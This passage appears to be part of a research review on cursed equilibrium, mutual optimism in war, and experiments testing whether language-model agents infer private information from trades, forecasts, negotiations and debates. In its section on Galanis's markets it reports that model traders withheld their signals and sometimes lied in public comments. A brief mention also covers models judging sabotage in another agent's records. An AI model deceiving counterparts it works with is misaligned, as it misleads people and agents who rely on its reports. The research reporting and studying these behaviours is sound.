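Most people are neither perfect reasoners nor completely naive. Eyster and Rabin's model, cursed equilibrium, covers the cases in between. A cursed player correctly predicts how often rivals choose each action but underestimates how much their choices depend on what they know. The parameter χ measures the size of this mistake, from 0 for a perfect reasoner to 1 for someone who infers nothing from rivals' actions.

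Suppose a rival takes action a. The player's new probability that the rival has information t is

P(t | a) = [(1 − χ) × s(a | t) / s(a) + χ] × P(t).

P(t) is the probability, before the rival acted, that it has information t, s(a | t) is how often rivals with information t take action a, and s(a) is how often rivals take action a overall.

In the dice game in which both must agree, suppose rivals agree to play on a 4, 5 or 6, so s(a) is 1/2. If χ is 0.5, a player whose rival agrees assigns a probability of 1/4 to each of 4, 5 and 6, and 1/12 to each of 1, 2 and 3. A player with a 5 then expects to win 1/4 before the cost of playing, but the true average is zero.

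If playing costs each player 0.05, the equilibria are:

| χ | Players agree to play on | How often they play |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.06 | Nothing | Never |
| 0.06 to 0.70 | 6 | 3% |
| 0.55 to 0.90 | 5 or 6 | 11% |
| 0.86 or more | 4, 5 or 6 | 25% |

Where the ranges overlap, either pattern can be an equilibrium. Never playing is also an equilibrium for every χ, because one player cannot start the game alone. A small mistake is enough to make two players with a 6 pay to play a game that is certain to end in a tie, but frequent play requires a large mistake.

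In Carrillo and Palfrey's game, it takes a large mistake to prevent any fights at all. If the settlement is worth M, cursed players fight only when their strength, as a fraction of the maximum, is above

1 − (1 − M)/χ,

and they always fight if χ is 1 − M or less. When M is 0.50, players with a χ of 0.5 always fight, while those with a χ of 0.8 retreat when their strength is below 37.5. Carrillo and Palfrey's best-fitting model combines cursedness with random errors and puts χ at about 0.85. Cursedness alone cannot explain the highest thresholds. When the settlement was worth 0.39, even a player who inferred nothing should have fought at any strength above 39, but the median threshold for those who chose first was 42.5.

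Eyster and Rabin find similar patterns elsewhere, including in an auction where two bidders each saw a number between 1 and 4. The prize was worth the sum of the two numbers, and the higher bidder paid the lower bid. Perfect reasoners would bid twice their own number. Bidders who inferred nothing would bid their own number plus 2.5, the average of the other bidder's number. Inexperienced bidders added 2.95 on average. In the company task, people usually offer $50 to $75, which is also more than the $37.50 that complete cursedness predicts. The model correctly predicts the direction of people's mistakes but understates their size in some cases.

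Cursed players also differ from players with different priors. Eyster and Rabin prove that cursed players who value the goods equally cannot have common knowledge that both will accept a trade. If they did, each would accept regardless of what they had privately learned, so acceptance would reveal nothing and cursed players would lose nothing by failing to draw inferences from it. By contrast, two sides with different theories of drone warfare can openly agree to fight.

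The model also weakens the argument that rivals will disclose their strength because silence makes them look weak. In an earlier example, a country's chance of winning was 0.25, 0.50 or 0.75, and it received a share of the prize equal to its rival's estimate of that chance. Suppose now that giving proof reduces its payoff by 0.05. If only the strongest type gives proof, a perfect reasoner puts a silent country's chance at 0.375, so the middle type does better by also giving proof, which leaves it with 0.45. But a rival with χ above 0.6 puts a silent country's chance above 0.45, so the middle type stays silent.

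Cursed equilibrium makes the same prediction whether players choose at the same time or in turn, although Carrillo and Palfrey's players seemed to behave differently in the two cases. *Cursed Sequential Equilibrium* (Fong, Lin and Palfrey, 2023) extends the model to games with several stages, which are closer to how an international crisis unfolds.

### A model of war based on the mistake

*A Game-Free Microfoundation of Mutual Optimism* (*Games*, 2019) uses a similar mistake to explain why both sides might expect too much from a war. In its model, each of two countries is equally likely to be rich, with resources worth 1, or poor, with nothing. Each knows only its own wealth. If they stay at peace, each keeps what it has. If they fight, the winner takes both countries' resources, less the cost of the war, and the loser gets nothing.

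Suppose that war costs the winner 0.05, equally rich countries each win half the time, and a rich country beats a poor one 90% of the time. A rich country that reasons correctly considers the two possible rivals separately:

- Against a rich rival, it has a 0.50 chance of winning 1.95, which is worth 0.975.
- Against a poor rival, it has a 0.90 chance of winning 0.95, which is worth 0.855.

War is therefore worth 0.915 on average to a rich country, less than the 1 it keeps in peace. A country that the article calls "informationally naive" multiplies its average chance of winning, 0.70, by the average winnings, 1.45. It values war at 1.015 and prefers to fight, because it overlooks that the rivals most worth defeating are also the hardest to defeat. If two naive rich countries face each other, they value war at a combined 2.03, although it would leave them only 1.95 between them.

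The article proves that this mistake always raises the payoff a country expects from war when stronger rivals are both harder to beat and more valuable to defeat. The mistake has no effect in Fearon's model, where the prize has a fixed size. The naive country estimates its average chance of winning correctly but overestimates the value of war.

The article is less closely linked to the no-war theorem than their shared idea of naivety suggests. In the article's main model, neither country makes any choices, so neither can learn from its rival's decisions. The mistake in that model is about how a rival's wealth affects the result of a war, whereas the dice players misjudge what a rival's consent reveals.

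The article has no data on wars or leaders. It relies on evidence of similar mistakes in auctions and markets, and argues that researchers can rarely observe leaders' beliefs directly. It also notes a lack of evidence that leaders systematically overestimate their chances of winning.

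## Whether AI agents infer from a counterpart's actions

Many people fail to work out what a rival's choice reveals, and language models may make the same mistake because they learn mostly from text that people wrote. Galanis (2026), in *Information Aggregation with AI Agents*, tested this by giving three models private information and letting them trade. To get the price right, each trader had to infer what the others knew from how they had moved the price.

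### Three traders with private signals

In each market, traders take turns trading a security that pays 1 if a company's profits exceed 1 million and 0 otherwise. The outcome depends on three yes-or-no signals, such as whether sales in one country were high, and each signal is equally likely to be yes or no. Trading lasts three, six or nine rounds, always in the same order. The traders know the rule that links the signals to the outcome and who can see which signals, but not what the others saw.

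The traders deal with a program rather than with each other. The program always quotes a price, which rises when they buy and falls when they sell. Under its formula, a trader who cares only about the current round does best by moving the price to their own estimate, so a trade works much like an announced estimate.

Galanis used four versions of the market. In the first three, each trader sees one signal. In the fourth, which is the hardest, each trader sees the other two traders' signals but not their own.

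| Version | Security pays if | True signals | Correct price after each of the first three turns | Third trader's naive estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | At least two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | 0.75 |
| Medium | All three are yes | Yes, yes, no | 0.25, 0.50, 0 | 0 |
| Hard | All three are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.25, 0.50, 1 | 0.25 |
| Very hard | Exactly two are yes | Yes, yes, yes | 0.50, 0.50, 0 | 0.50 |

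In the easy version, trader 1 sees a yes and moves the price to 0.75. A no would have led to a price of 0.25, so trader 2 can infer that the first signal was yes. Trader 2 also has a yes and, knowing there are two, moves the price to 1.

The very hard version takes more steps:

1. Trader 1 sees that signals 2 and 3 are both yes. The security pays only if signal 1 is no, so trader 1 sets the price at 0.50. If both had been no, the price would have gone to 0. Everyone can now infer that at least one of signals 2 and 3 is yes.
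2. Trader 2 sees that signals 1 and 3 are yes and leaves the price at 0.50. If signal 3 had been no, trader 2 would have known that signal 2 was yes. The price would then have moved to 1 or 0, depending on signal 1.
3. Trader 3 can therefore infer from the unchanged price that signal 3 is yes. All three signals are yes, so the security is worth nothing.

In one version of the "dirty faces" puzzle, three girls each wear a red hat and can see only the other two hats. A teacher announces that at least one hat is red. The first girl says she does not know the colour of her own hat, and the second says the same. The third can then work out that hers is red.

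### Why the price should reach the truth

Traders can agree on a price too early, like the two sides at the mountain passes, who each put their chances at 1/2 whatever they knew. Galanis chose separable securities, which rule this out. As long as the value of a separable security is still uncertain, no price can match every trader's estimate in every state that remains possible, so somebody may still have a reason to trade.

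Galanis relies on a 2012 theorem by the economist Michael Ostrovsky. In any equilibrium, the price of a separable security approaches its true value, whatever the starting price and whether or not the traders plan ahead. The theorem assumes trading can go on forever. But if the traders care only about the current round, and all know this, three turns are enough in all four versions, so the harder versions should make no difference to perfect reasoners.

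### What the first models did

In January 2026, Galanis ran 1,772 markets with eight models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, arranged in twelve teams. In the median market, the final price implied a probability for the correct outcome of nearly 1 in the easy and medium versions, 0.73 in the hard version and 0.5 in the very hard one.

The medium version is weak evidence of inference, because trader 3 always trades last and sees a no, which is enough to show that the security is worthless. The easy version is better evidence, because a trader 3 who inferred nothing would leave the price at 0.75. In the hard version, the median price was well above the naive estimate of 0.25, but this may be partly luck. The weakest teams ended up at about 0.75 in both the hard and the very hard versions, although the security was worth 1 in one and 0 in the other.

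Galanis also tested several changes that theory predicts should not matter. Prices were no more accurate when traders could post public comments, when there were more rounds, or when traders were told to maximise their profits over the whole market. They were also no more accurate in another 1,728 markets where traders first read a summary of the earlier results. The result for comments is informative because the experiment was large enough to detect even a modest effect on the average error. The result for the profit instruction is less informative because, in the hard version, the experiment could not reliably have detected an effect on the median market even if the instruction had removed the error completely.

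### Newer models

In April 2026, Galanis ran 576 more markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the shares of markets that ended within 0.1 of the true value, more than 0.9 away from it ("confidently wrong"), and within 0.1 of 0.5.

| Version | Close to the truth, January | April | Confidently wrong, January | April | Near 0.5, January | April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
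| Easy | 68.5% | 80.6% | 5.8% | 0% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Medium | 69.3% | 100% | 15.2% | 0% | 4.6% | 0% |
| Hard | 44.0% | 51.4% | 26.4% | 18.8% | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Very hard | 18.7% | 16.7% | 30.3% | 10.4% | 37.6% | 66.0% |

The newer models were more accurate in every version except the hardest, where they mostly replaced confident errors with prices near 0.5. Galanis describes this as indecision, but it could also be a failure to infer anything from others' actions, since 0.5 is the naive estimate in that version. A model that fails in this way would look cautious here but overconfident in the example with two hidden armies, where a strong side's naive estimate of its chances is 0.70.

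Developers have released stronger models since April, so these results may understate what current models can do. Some newer experiments use those models but address different questions. *Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (2026) tests Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol in a game about investment. In one of their games, Erdogan and colleagues told agents to use only the information about their counterpart that the prompt provided, which may have discouraged the agents from inferring anything from offers.

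### What the traders withheld

When comments were allowed, the three traders could have solved any of the markets by stating their signals. But a trader who expects to trade again has a reason to withhold information, because the others could use it first.

Each trader also wrote private notes that it could read on later turns. These averaged 83.5 words, and the public comments averaged 40. A comment can be shorter without hiding anything, so Galanis had Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each comment revealed the trader's signal, withheld it or lied about it. Traders concealed more in the three harder versions than in the easy one. They also concealed more after reading the summary of earlier results, which included the finding that comments did not affect accuracy.

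Traders were more open in rounds 3, 6 and 9. Galanis concludes that the models were reacting to the possible market lengths named in the prompt and not to their own remaining turns. A trader loses nothing by revealing its signal on its last turn, so planning could explain more openness then. But in six-round markets, traders 1 and 2 had their last turns in rounds 4 and 5, and neither was much more open in those rounds. In nine-round markets, traders were more open in round 6, although trader 3 still had a turn to come.

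### A counterpart that never refuses

The no-trade theorem depends on what each side can infer from the other's willingness to trade. In Galanis's markets, the other side is a program that accepts every trade, so its acceptance reveals nothing. The program also pays traders for improving the price, so they can all gain on average, which is impossible when they bet only against each other. The experiment therefore tests whether models can learn from trades others have already made, not whether they would refuse a bet after asking why anyone would offer it.

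The traders still lost an average of 46 each in the first wave. If they had all traded correctly, they would have made an average profit of 25 each. Gemini 3 Flash was the only model that made a profit on average.

A market in which traders need each other's consent would be closer to the theorem. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes one in which ten GPT-5.2 agents, each with private evidence, trade with one another. In pilot runs, agents with a low tolerance for risk rarely traded and mostly chose the alternative investments, so the experimenters excluded those agents. This makes sense for a study of active markets, but a test of no-trade reasoning would need to keep the agents that refuse to trade and find out why they refuse.

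A price close to an asset's true value is also weak evidence that traders infer from each other's actions when every trader can calculate that value. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o kept an asset's price near its true value of 14, but all the traders had the information needed to calculate it.

### Auctions and puzzles

It is hard to find published results for language models on the company-buying task or on bets that nobody should accept. Common-value auctions test a similar inference. The item is worth the same to every bidder, but each has a private estimate of its value, so bidders should allow for the winner's curse.

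*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested five models. All five, like people, suffered a worse winner's curse when winners paid their own bid than when they paid the second-highest bid. One of them, GPT-5 mini, bid almost perfectly in the auctions it completed where each bidder knew what the item was worth to them. It could therefore calculate a good bid when it had nothing to infer from winning about the item's value.

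In *Beyond Memorization*, Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026) tested nine models on puzzles like the hat puzzle, using three well-known stories and four new ones. The table shows four of the models' scores, which range from 0 to 1 and give equal weight to cases where the right answer is "yes" and those where it is "no".

| Model | Everyone sees everyone else, known stories | New stories | Each sees a random few, known stories | New stories |
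|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.34 | 0.56 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.99 | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.61 |

When every character can see all the others, a simple formula gives the answer, and the models applied it even when the story was new. When each character sees only some of the others, solving the puzzle requires ruling out possibilities one by one, and all four models did much worse. This may help explain the results in Galanis's hardest markets, which changed the puzzle's rules as well as its story. The models there could describe the hat puzzle when asked about it separately, but they never mentioned it in their messages while trading.

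The other five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, did no better than guessing even on the standard puzzle. But the prompt required the answer before the explanation, so a model that did not reason before replying had little chance of solving the puzzle.

Agents that can run code may not need to do this reasoning unaided. Gabay and colleagues calculated the right answers with a short program that eliminates possibilities, and they suggest testing models with access to tools. In *Cattle Trade* (2026), a game of bidding and bluffing, a simple program that counted cards finished ahead of six of the seven language models, although these were all cheaper models using little reasoning.

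### Sorting counterparts by what they refuse

An agent can also learn something from a counterpart's refusal. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) ran 15,000 negotiations of up to ten rounds each, in which five models bought and sold goods. Each seller had a secret minimum price and each buyer a secret maximum.

OpenAI's o3 was the most successful seller. It opened at about three times its minimum, then gave up an average of 55% of its remaining margin each round. A seller following this pattern with a minimum of $100 would ask for $304, then about $192, then about $141. If buyers accept the first price within their limit, one with a limit of $200 pays $192 and one with a limit of $150 pays $141. The falling price separates buyers by how much they are willing to pay, as long as those with high limits do not wait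 for a lower price.

o3 took 88.4% of the gains from completed deals when it sold to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 67.7% when it sold to a copy of itself. Bergemann and colleagues interpret this as a seller discovering what each buyer will pay. But all the pairs negotiated over the same goods, so the difference reflects how hard the buyers bargained, not what the goods were worth to them. The prompt also advised the models to open aggressively and pace their concessions. A seller that lowers its price on a fixed schedule can get higher prices from buyers who accept sooner without inferring anything from refusals.

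When a deal was possible, o3 reached one in 95.6% of its negotiations as a seller and 98.0% as a buyer. Others failed more often, for different reasons:

- Gemini 2.5 Pro conceded more slowly than any other seller. It took 72.6% of the gains when it sold but had the lowest completion rate of the sellers, 91.7%, as the risk-return trade-off would predict.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash conceded faster than any other buyer but completed only 86.4% of its purchases. Bergemann and colleagues link this to its tendency to walk away early.

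In a third of the negotiations, no price could satisfy both sides. GPT-4.1 still sold below its own minimum in 11.5% of these cases when the buyer was o3. It knew its minimum, so it could have avoided this mistake without inferring anything. In a dispute, an agent that gives in like this would avoid a fight by accepting a settlement worth less to it than fighting.

### A test with private strength

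None of these experiments privately tells each of two models its own strength and asks it whether to fight. A researcher could run such a test with the dice game, in which the player with the higher roll wins 1 from the other, by telling the model what rule its rival follows.

| Rules | Model's roll | Rival's rule | Naive expectation before the cost | Correct expectation before the cost | Right choice |
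|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both must agree to play | 5 | Agrees on 4 or more | 1/2 | 0 | Decline |
| Either can force the game | 3 | Forces it on 4 or more | −1/6 | 2/3 | Force the game |

A model that always avoids conflict would get only the first question right, and an aggressive model would get only the second right. A model that works out what its rival's choice reveals would get both right. Without the second question, researchers could mistake a trained reluctance to fight for good reasoning.

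The researcher could then describe armies instead of dice and leave the rival's rule unstated, so that the model had to work it out. A further version could omit the rules of the game, since real disputes rarely come with a list of payoffs. *KWBench* (2026), which tests whether models recognise such problems unprompted, finds that they consistently take a counterpart's stated position at face value. One example is a job candidate's claim to have a competing offer of $210,000, which the employer cannot check.

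## Whether language models converge when they exchange forecasts

Agents that state their forecasts openly should learn from each other more easily than the traders in Galanis's markets did. Researchers have often had language models exchange forecasts, mostly as partners looking for the best joint answer. The models' estimates usually move closer together, but only some of the ways this can happen resemble the reasoning in the agreement theorems.

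### Inference, herding and persuasion

Perfect reasoners reach the same estimate by inferring the evidence behind each other's estimates. Agents can also agree by copying the majority (herding) or by giving in to whoever argues most forcefully.

A researcher could tell inference from copying with the earlier example of two scouts, each right four times in five. When both scouts name side 1, perfect reasoners move from 0.80 to 0.94, while agents that merely average their forecasts stay at 0.80. The scouts must agree for this test to work, because when they name different winners, both kinds of agent move from 0.80 and 0.20 to 0.50.

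Hanson also proved that perfect reasoners' estimates do not drift in a predictable direction. In the scouts example, each side's forecast of a side 1 victory averages 0.50 over all cases, both before and after the sides compare forecasts. The forecasts still become more accurate, as the average probability each side gives to the true winner rises from 0.68 when it has one scout's report to 0.76 when it can also infer the other's. If models learn from each other's forecasts, the probability they give to the truth should also rise.

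### Panels that forecast real events

Schneider and Schramm (2025), in *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 202 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. In groups of three, the models forecast each question, read each other's forecasts and reasoning, and then forecast again. The group's forecast was the median of its members' forecasts.

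The table gives the average log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always answered 50% would score 0.69. The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the exchange made no difference.

| Group | Background information | Before | After | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
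| Three different models | Different for each | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Different for each | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Mixed groups improved by about 4%, and identical groups did not improve. The evidence for the improvement is fairly weak because only one of the four changes is significant at the 0.05 level, and it would not be significant at 0.0125, the threshold under a common correction for running four tests.

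Exchanging forecasts should help most when each model has different information. This experiment could not show that, because the information was of little use. Models given all of it did not make significantly better first forecasts than models given none.

Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas (2026), in *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds*, used the smaller models Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. Groups of three talked in a chat room for up to ten rounds, with instructions to try to reach consensus. Their messages averaged seven words. In one study, the models forecast 44 results at the 2026 football World Cup. The average of four groups' agreed forecasts was more accurate than the average of 12 independent forecasts for 31 of the 44 results.

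The groups did about as well as Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet real money, although the models had no information about events after July 2025. But the sample was only 44 results, and even the average of the independent forecasts was not clearly worse than the market.

Gemini did better alone than the groups. If the groups had known how reliable each member was and weighted its forecasts accordingly, they should have done at least as well as Gemini. But they had no easy way to know, because the best model varied by task. Gemini was also the best at estimating the number of discs in a jar, but Claude was the best at predicting which research papers human reviewers had accepted.

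In the jar study, seeing the other models' numbers made the estimates more accurate, and talking with the other models helped more. All three models saw the same photograph, so they had no private evidence to pool, and the improvement probably came from correcting each other's mistakes. Groups of three copies of the same model gained nothing from talking about either the jars or the papers.

All 600 groups that discussed the research papers reached consensus, as did 149 of the 150 that looked for sabotage in records of another AI agent's work. When the models rated the sabotage cases again privately, they repeated their group's score 417 times out of 447. This shows that the models can converge, but because the prompt asked for consensus, these results are weak evidence about whether they do so by inference.

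### Shared and separate evidence

*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) used documents that contained more useful information. Three copies of GPT-5.4 mini forecast 250 questions from Polymarket and 231 from FutureX, another set of forecasting questions, with up to 20 documents for each Polymarket question. In one version, every copy read all the documents. In another, each copy read the most relevant half and a separate share of the rest. The table gives the average squared error of the group's forecast after one exchange.

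| What the copies read | What they exchanged | Polymarket | FutureX |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same documents | Arguments and probabilities | 0.1815 | 0.2433 |
| The same documents | Arguments only | 0.1649 | 0.2426 |
| Partly different documents | Arguments only | 0.1647 | 0.2212 |

On the Polymarket questions, copies that had read the same documents did worse when they saw each other's probabilities. They would have done slightly better by ignoring the documents and always answering 23.2%, the share of questions whose answer was yes. The copies seem to have herded. After one exchange, their disagreement had shrunk by about three-quarters and their errors were almost perfectly correlated, even though the probabilities contained no new evidence, since every copy had already read all the documents.

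On FutureX, dividing the documents among the copies made a difference, but hiding the probabilities made almost none. Li and colleagues conclude that differences in evidence drive the improvement. Their FutureX results support this better than their Polymarket results, where copies that read the same documents but could not see each other's probabilities did just as well as copies that divided the documents.

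The exchange itself added little. On Polymarket, copies with partly different documents scored 0.1698 without an exchange and 0.1647 after one, a difference that could be due to chance. When they exchanged only probabilities, they scored 0.1687.

Whether exchanging probabilities is enough depends on how the pieces of evidence combine. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which exchanging estimates reveals nothing, as with the two mountain passes. One agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered, and another knows which one arrived.

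In a more detailed version of the task, Chu and Shen combined the agents' probabilities with a formula and got the right answer in 44 of 60 cases. When the agents shared the facts instead, a model got all 60 right. Two of the three models tested had stated exactly the right probabilities, so their errors came from facts the probabilities didn't convey. In another task, three agents each had a sensor reading with independent errors, like the reports of the two scouts, and the two models' combined probabilities always matched the estimate based on all the evidence.

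An agent that receives the facts may still use them incorrectly. Qwen3.5-27B found the right entry in only 22 of 25 cases when another agent sent it a table of 1,024 entries. With a reasoning limit eight times as large, it found the right entry in all 25.

### Debate and voting

In multi-agent debate, several models answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) compared nine forms of debate with a simple vote on the first answers, using five copies of a small model and seven sets of questions.

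| Model | One copy alone | Best form of debate | Vote without debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 73.8% | 76.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 69.9% | 72.4% |

Voting did better than debate on average with both models, but for Qwen the whole advantage came from two sets of mathematics questions. On each of the other five sets, at least one form of debate beat voting by one to three percentage points, though choosing the best of nine forms after seeing the results overstates debate's performance.

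On the arithmetic problems, a vote on the copies' first answers was right for 99% of the problems. After three rounds of debate in which every copy saw all the others' answers, a vote was right for only 67%. The correct answer therefore lost its lead in at least 32% of the problems.

Copying can make the majority's answer less accurate even if the average agent gets no worse. Suppose five agents are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. A majority of them will be right 94% of the time. If they then talk until they all give the same answer, and each is still right 80% of the time, the majority will be right only 80% of the time.

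Choi and colleagues model a debater as an agent that counts each answer it sees as one more vote for that answer. They prove that if the agent's peers are on average as confident in the right answer as it is, its confidence in that answer stays the same on average. In the experiments, the copies' average accuracy stayed roughly the same from round to round, as the model predicts.

This differs from Hanson's result, although both concern averages that do not change. In Hanson's setting, the listener asks what evidence lies behind a number, so its confidence in the truth rises on average, from 0.68 to 0.76 in the scouts example. An agent that only counts answers gains no confidence in the truth on average.

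To measure how much accuracy the copies lost by abandoning correct answers, Choi and colleagues ran debates in which a copy that had given the right answer could not change it. Accuracy after five rounds rose from 70.8% to 82.9%. Some of this gain came from copies that kept the right answer and so had more chances to persuade others. The method cannot be used in practice because it requires knowing the right answers. However, accuracy also rose, to 75.2%, when copies had to keep any answer that matched the majority's.

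Some models also change their probabilities when they receive no new evidence. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (Pokharel and Dantu, 2026), three copies of a model diagnosed the same patient from the same symptoms. Over five rounds, each copy saw one other copy's previous answer. With Llama 3.1 70B, the probability of the right diagnosis repeatedly rose above what any copy had given it at the start.

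Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a hidden "anchor", a belief that keeps pulling a copy's answer towards it whatever the other copy says. Good inference can also move estimates beyond their starting range, as when the two sides with scouts go from 0.80 to 0.94, but these copies had no separate evidence to infer from. For Llama, anchors calculated from two runs of a case explained an average of 44% of the variation in how the answers changed in a third run. A perfect reasoner would show no such pull, because it would have stated the belief at the start. The study covered only ten diseases, and the anchors had no predictive value for gpt-oss-20b, one of the other two models.

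### What agreement between copies is worth

Chang and Chang (2026) argue in *TRACE*, a proposal for recording how AI agents reach their decisions, that agreement among five copies of a model should not count as five pieces of evidence for a forecast. Repeated answers from one model come from closely related probability distributions, so their agreement may reflect the model rather than the world. This argument is theoretical, but it fits the finding that groups of identical models gain nothing from talking.

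Aumann's theorem does not make such agreement more trustworthy, because agents can agree without having learned anything from each other. The theorem also applies to a debate between models only if they share a prior and update correctly, and the herding results suggest that they may not update correctly.

A standard formula in statistics shows how quickly correlation reduces the value of extra forecasts. If n forecasts have errors of the same typical size, and the correlation between any two errors is r, then their average is as precise as the average of

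n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasts. When r is 0.5, five copies are worth 5/3, or about 1.7, independent forecasters, and a hundred copies are worth just under two. When r is 0.9, five copies are worth about 1.1.

Still, as with the two mountain passes, a shared forecast from copies of the same model can prevent conflict between two sides even if it is wrong.

### Partners who exchange probabilities

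Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) build directly on agreement theory in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*. They ask whether partners should tell each other which action they prefer or how likely they think each action is to be right.

A small example based on theirs shows what can get lost. A and B must choose between options 1 and 2:

1. A starts by giving option 1 a probability of 0.70.
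2. B knows a fact that moves this to either 0.85 or 0.55. Here it is 0.55, and B announces that.
3. A knows another fact, whose meaning depends on B's. Having worked out B's fact from the number, A moves to 0.45, and they choose option 2.

If A and B could name only the option they preferred, B would have named option 1 whatever its fact was, so A would have learned nothing and they would have chosen option 1. In this example, partners who name only options make the wrong choice a quarter of the time.

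This works only if the probabilities are reliable. Suppose A's opening figure of 0.70 pulls B's announcement up from 0.55 to 0.72. A expects to hear either 0.85 or 0.55, and 0.72 is closer to 0.85, so A draws the wrong conclusion about B's fact. If A knew how far B tends to shift towards the figure it has just heard, A could correct 0.72 back to 0.55.

Shi and colleagues then tested four OpenAI models, including GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 mini, on small mazes. Two agents each saw only half of the maze and took turns sending short messages before choosing a move. Stating probabilities worked no better than naming a move for three of the models, and only slightly better for GPT-4.1 mini.

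After four rounds, all four models solved at least twice as many mazes on average when a small neural network corrected their probabilities as they did without the correction. The network had learned from 100 other mazes how often each move was right, given the probabilities an agent stated and those it had just received. This correction approximates the conversation calibration that Collina and colleagues use in place of perfect reasoning.

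Some of the improvement came simply from avoiding up and left, since the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. A crude rule that overrode any forecast favouring up or left helped GPT-5.4 nano about as much as the network did. For GPT-5, the network helped slightly more than the rule.

Models sometimes did worse when their partners sent more information. When GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 nano received their partner's full response instead of a list of probabilities, they solved almost no mazes. GPT-5.4 nano could solve more than 85% of the mazes when it saw the whole maze, so it probably had trouble using its partner's message. The copies of GPT-5.4 mini that forecast Polymarket questions, by contrast, did well when they exchanged arguments and cited documents.

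The agents in all these experiments were partners, with no reason to mislead each other. The correction also requires a record of right answers, which rivals would rarely have.

### Opponents who both expect to win

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, tested models in a situation closer to that of rivals before a fight. They paired ten models to debate six policy questions in three rounds of speeches. After each of its speeches, a model stated its chance of winning as a bet from 0 to 100. It had read its opponent's speeches from earlier rounds but not from the current one.

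The table gives the average forecasts for 60 debates of each type. The last column shows how large the two sides' combined losses from fighting would have to be, as a share of the prize's value, to leave a bargaining range if the average closing forecasts were about a fight.

| Debaters | Opening forecast | Closing forecast | Debates in which both ended above 75% | Combined cost needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
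| Different models | 72.9% | 83.3% | 61.7% | 0.67 |
| Copies, told that they were equally capable | 64.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% | 0.50 |
| Copies that could also see each other's bets | 63.5% | 74.2% | 33.3% | 0.48 |
| Copies, told that each had exactly a 50% chance | 50.0% | 57.1% | 0% | 0.14 |

Exactly one side wins each debate, so correct forecasts must average 50% over all the debates, and the models' average of 72.9% is a sign of overconfidence. Prasad and Nguyen also call it logically impossible for both sides to be more than 75% sure of winning. This is too strong for a single debate, because each model had just written a speech that its opponent had not seen. Two perfect reasoners can both be confident if each has private evidence, like the two sides with strong armies.

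Both sides' average confidence also rose predictably as they heard more from their opponents, whereas perfect reasoners' average would have stayed the same. Showing the models each other's bets made little difference. In the agreement theorems, an opponent's high forecast is evidence against an agent's own, but these models did not treat it that way.

People make a similar mistake. In a study that Prasad and Nguyen cite, college debaters put their chances of winning at 65% on average, though their forecasts varied much more than the models' did.

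Changing the prompt reduced the rise in confidence. When the instructions told a model to think about why its opponent might win, average confidence rose only from 67.0% to 70.1%. Copies that were told they faced a highly skilled debater started at 63.9%, almost as high as without that prompt, but their confidence then rose by 6.7 percentage points instead of 11.1.

These debates used models from early 2025 or before, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and developers have since released much stronger ones. The models also had no option to settle instead of competing, so the debates show how opponents forecast a contest but not whether they would choose to enter it.
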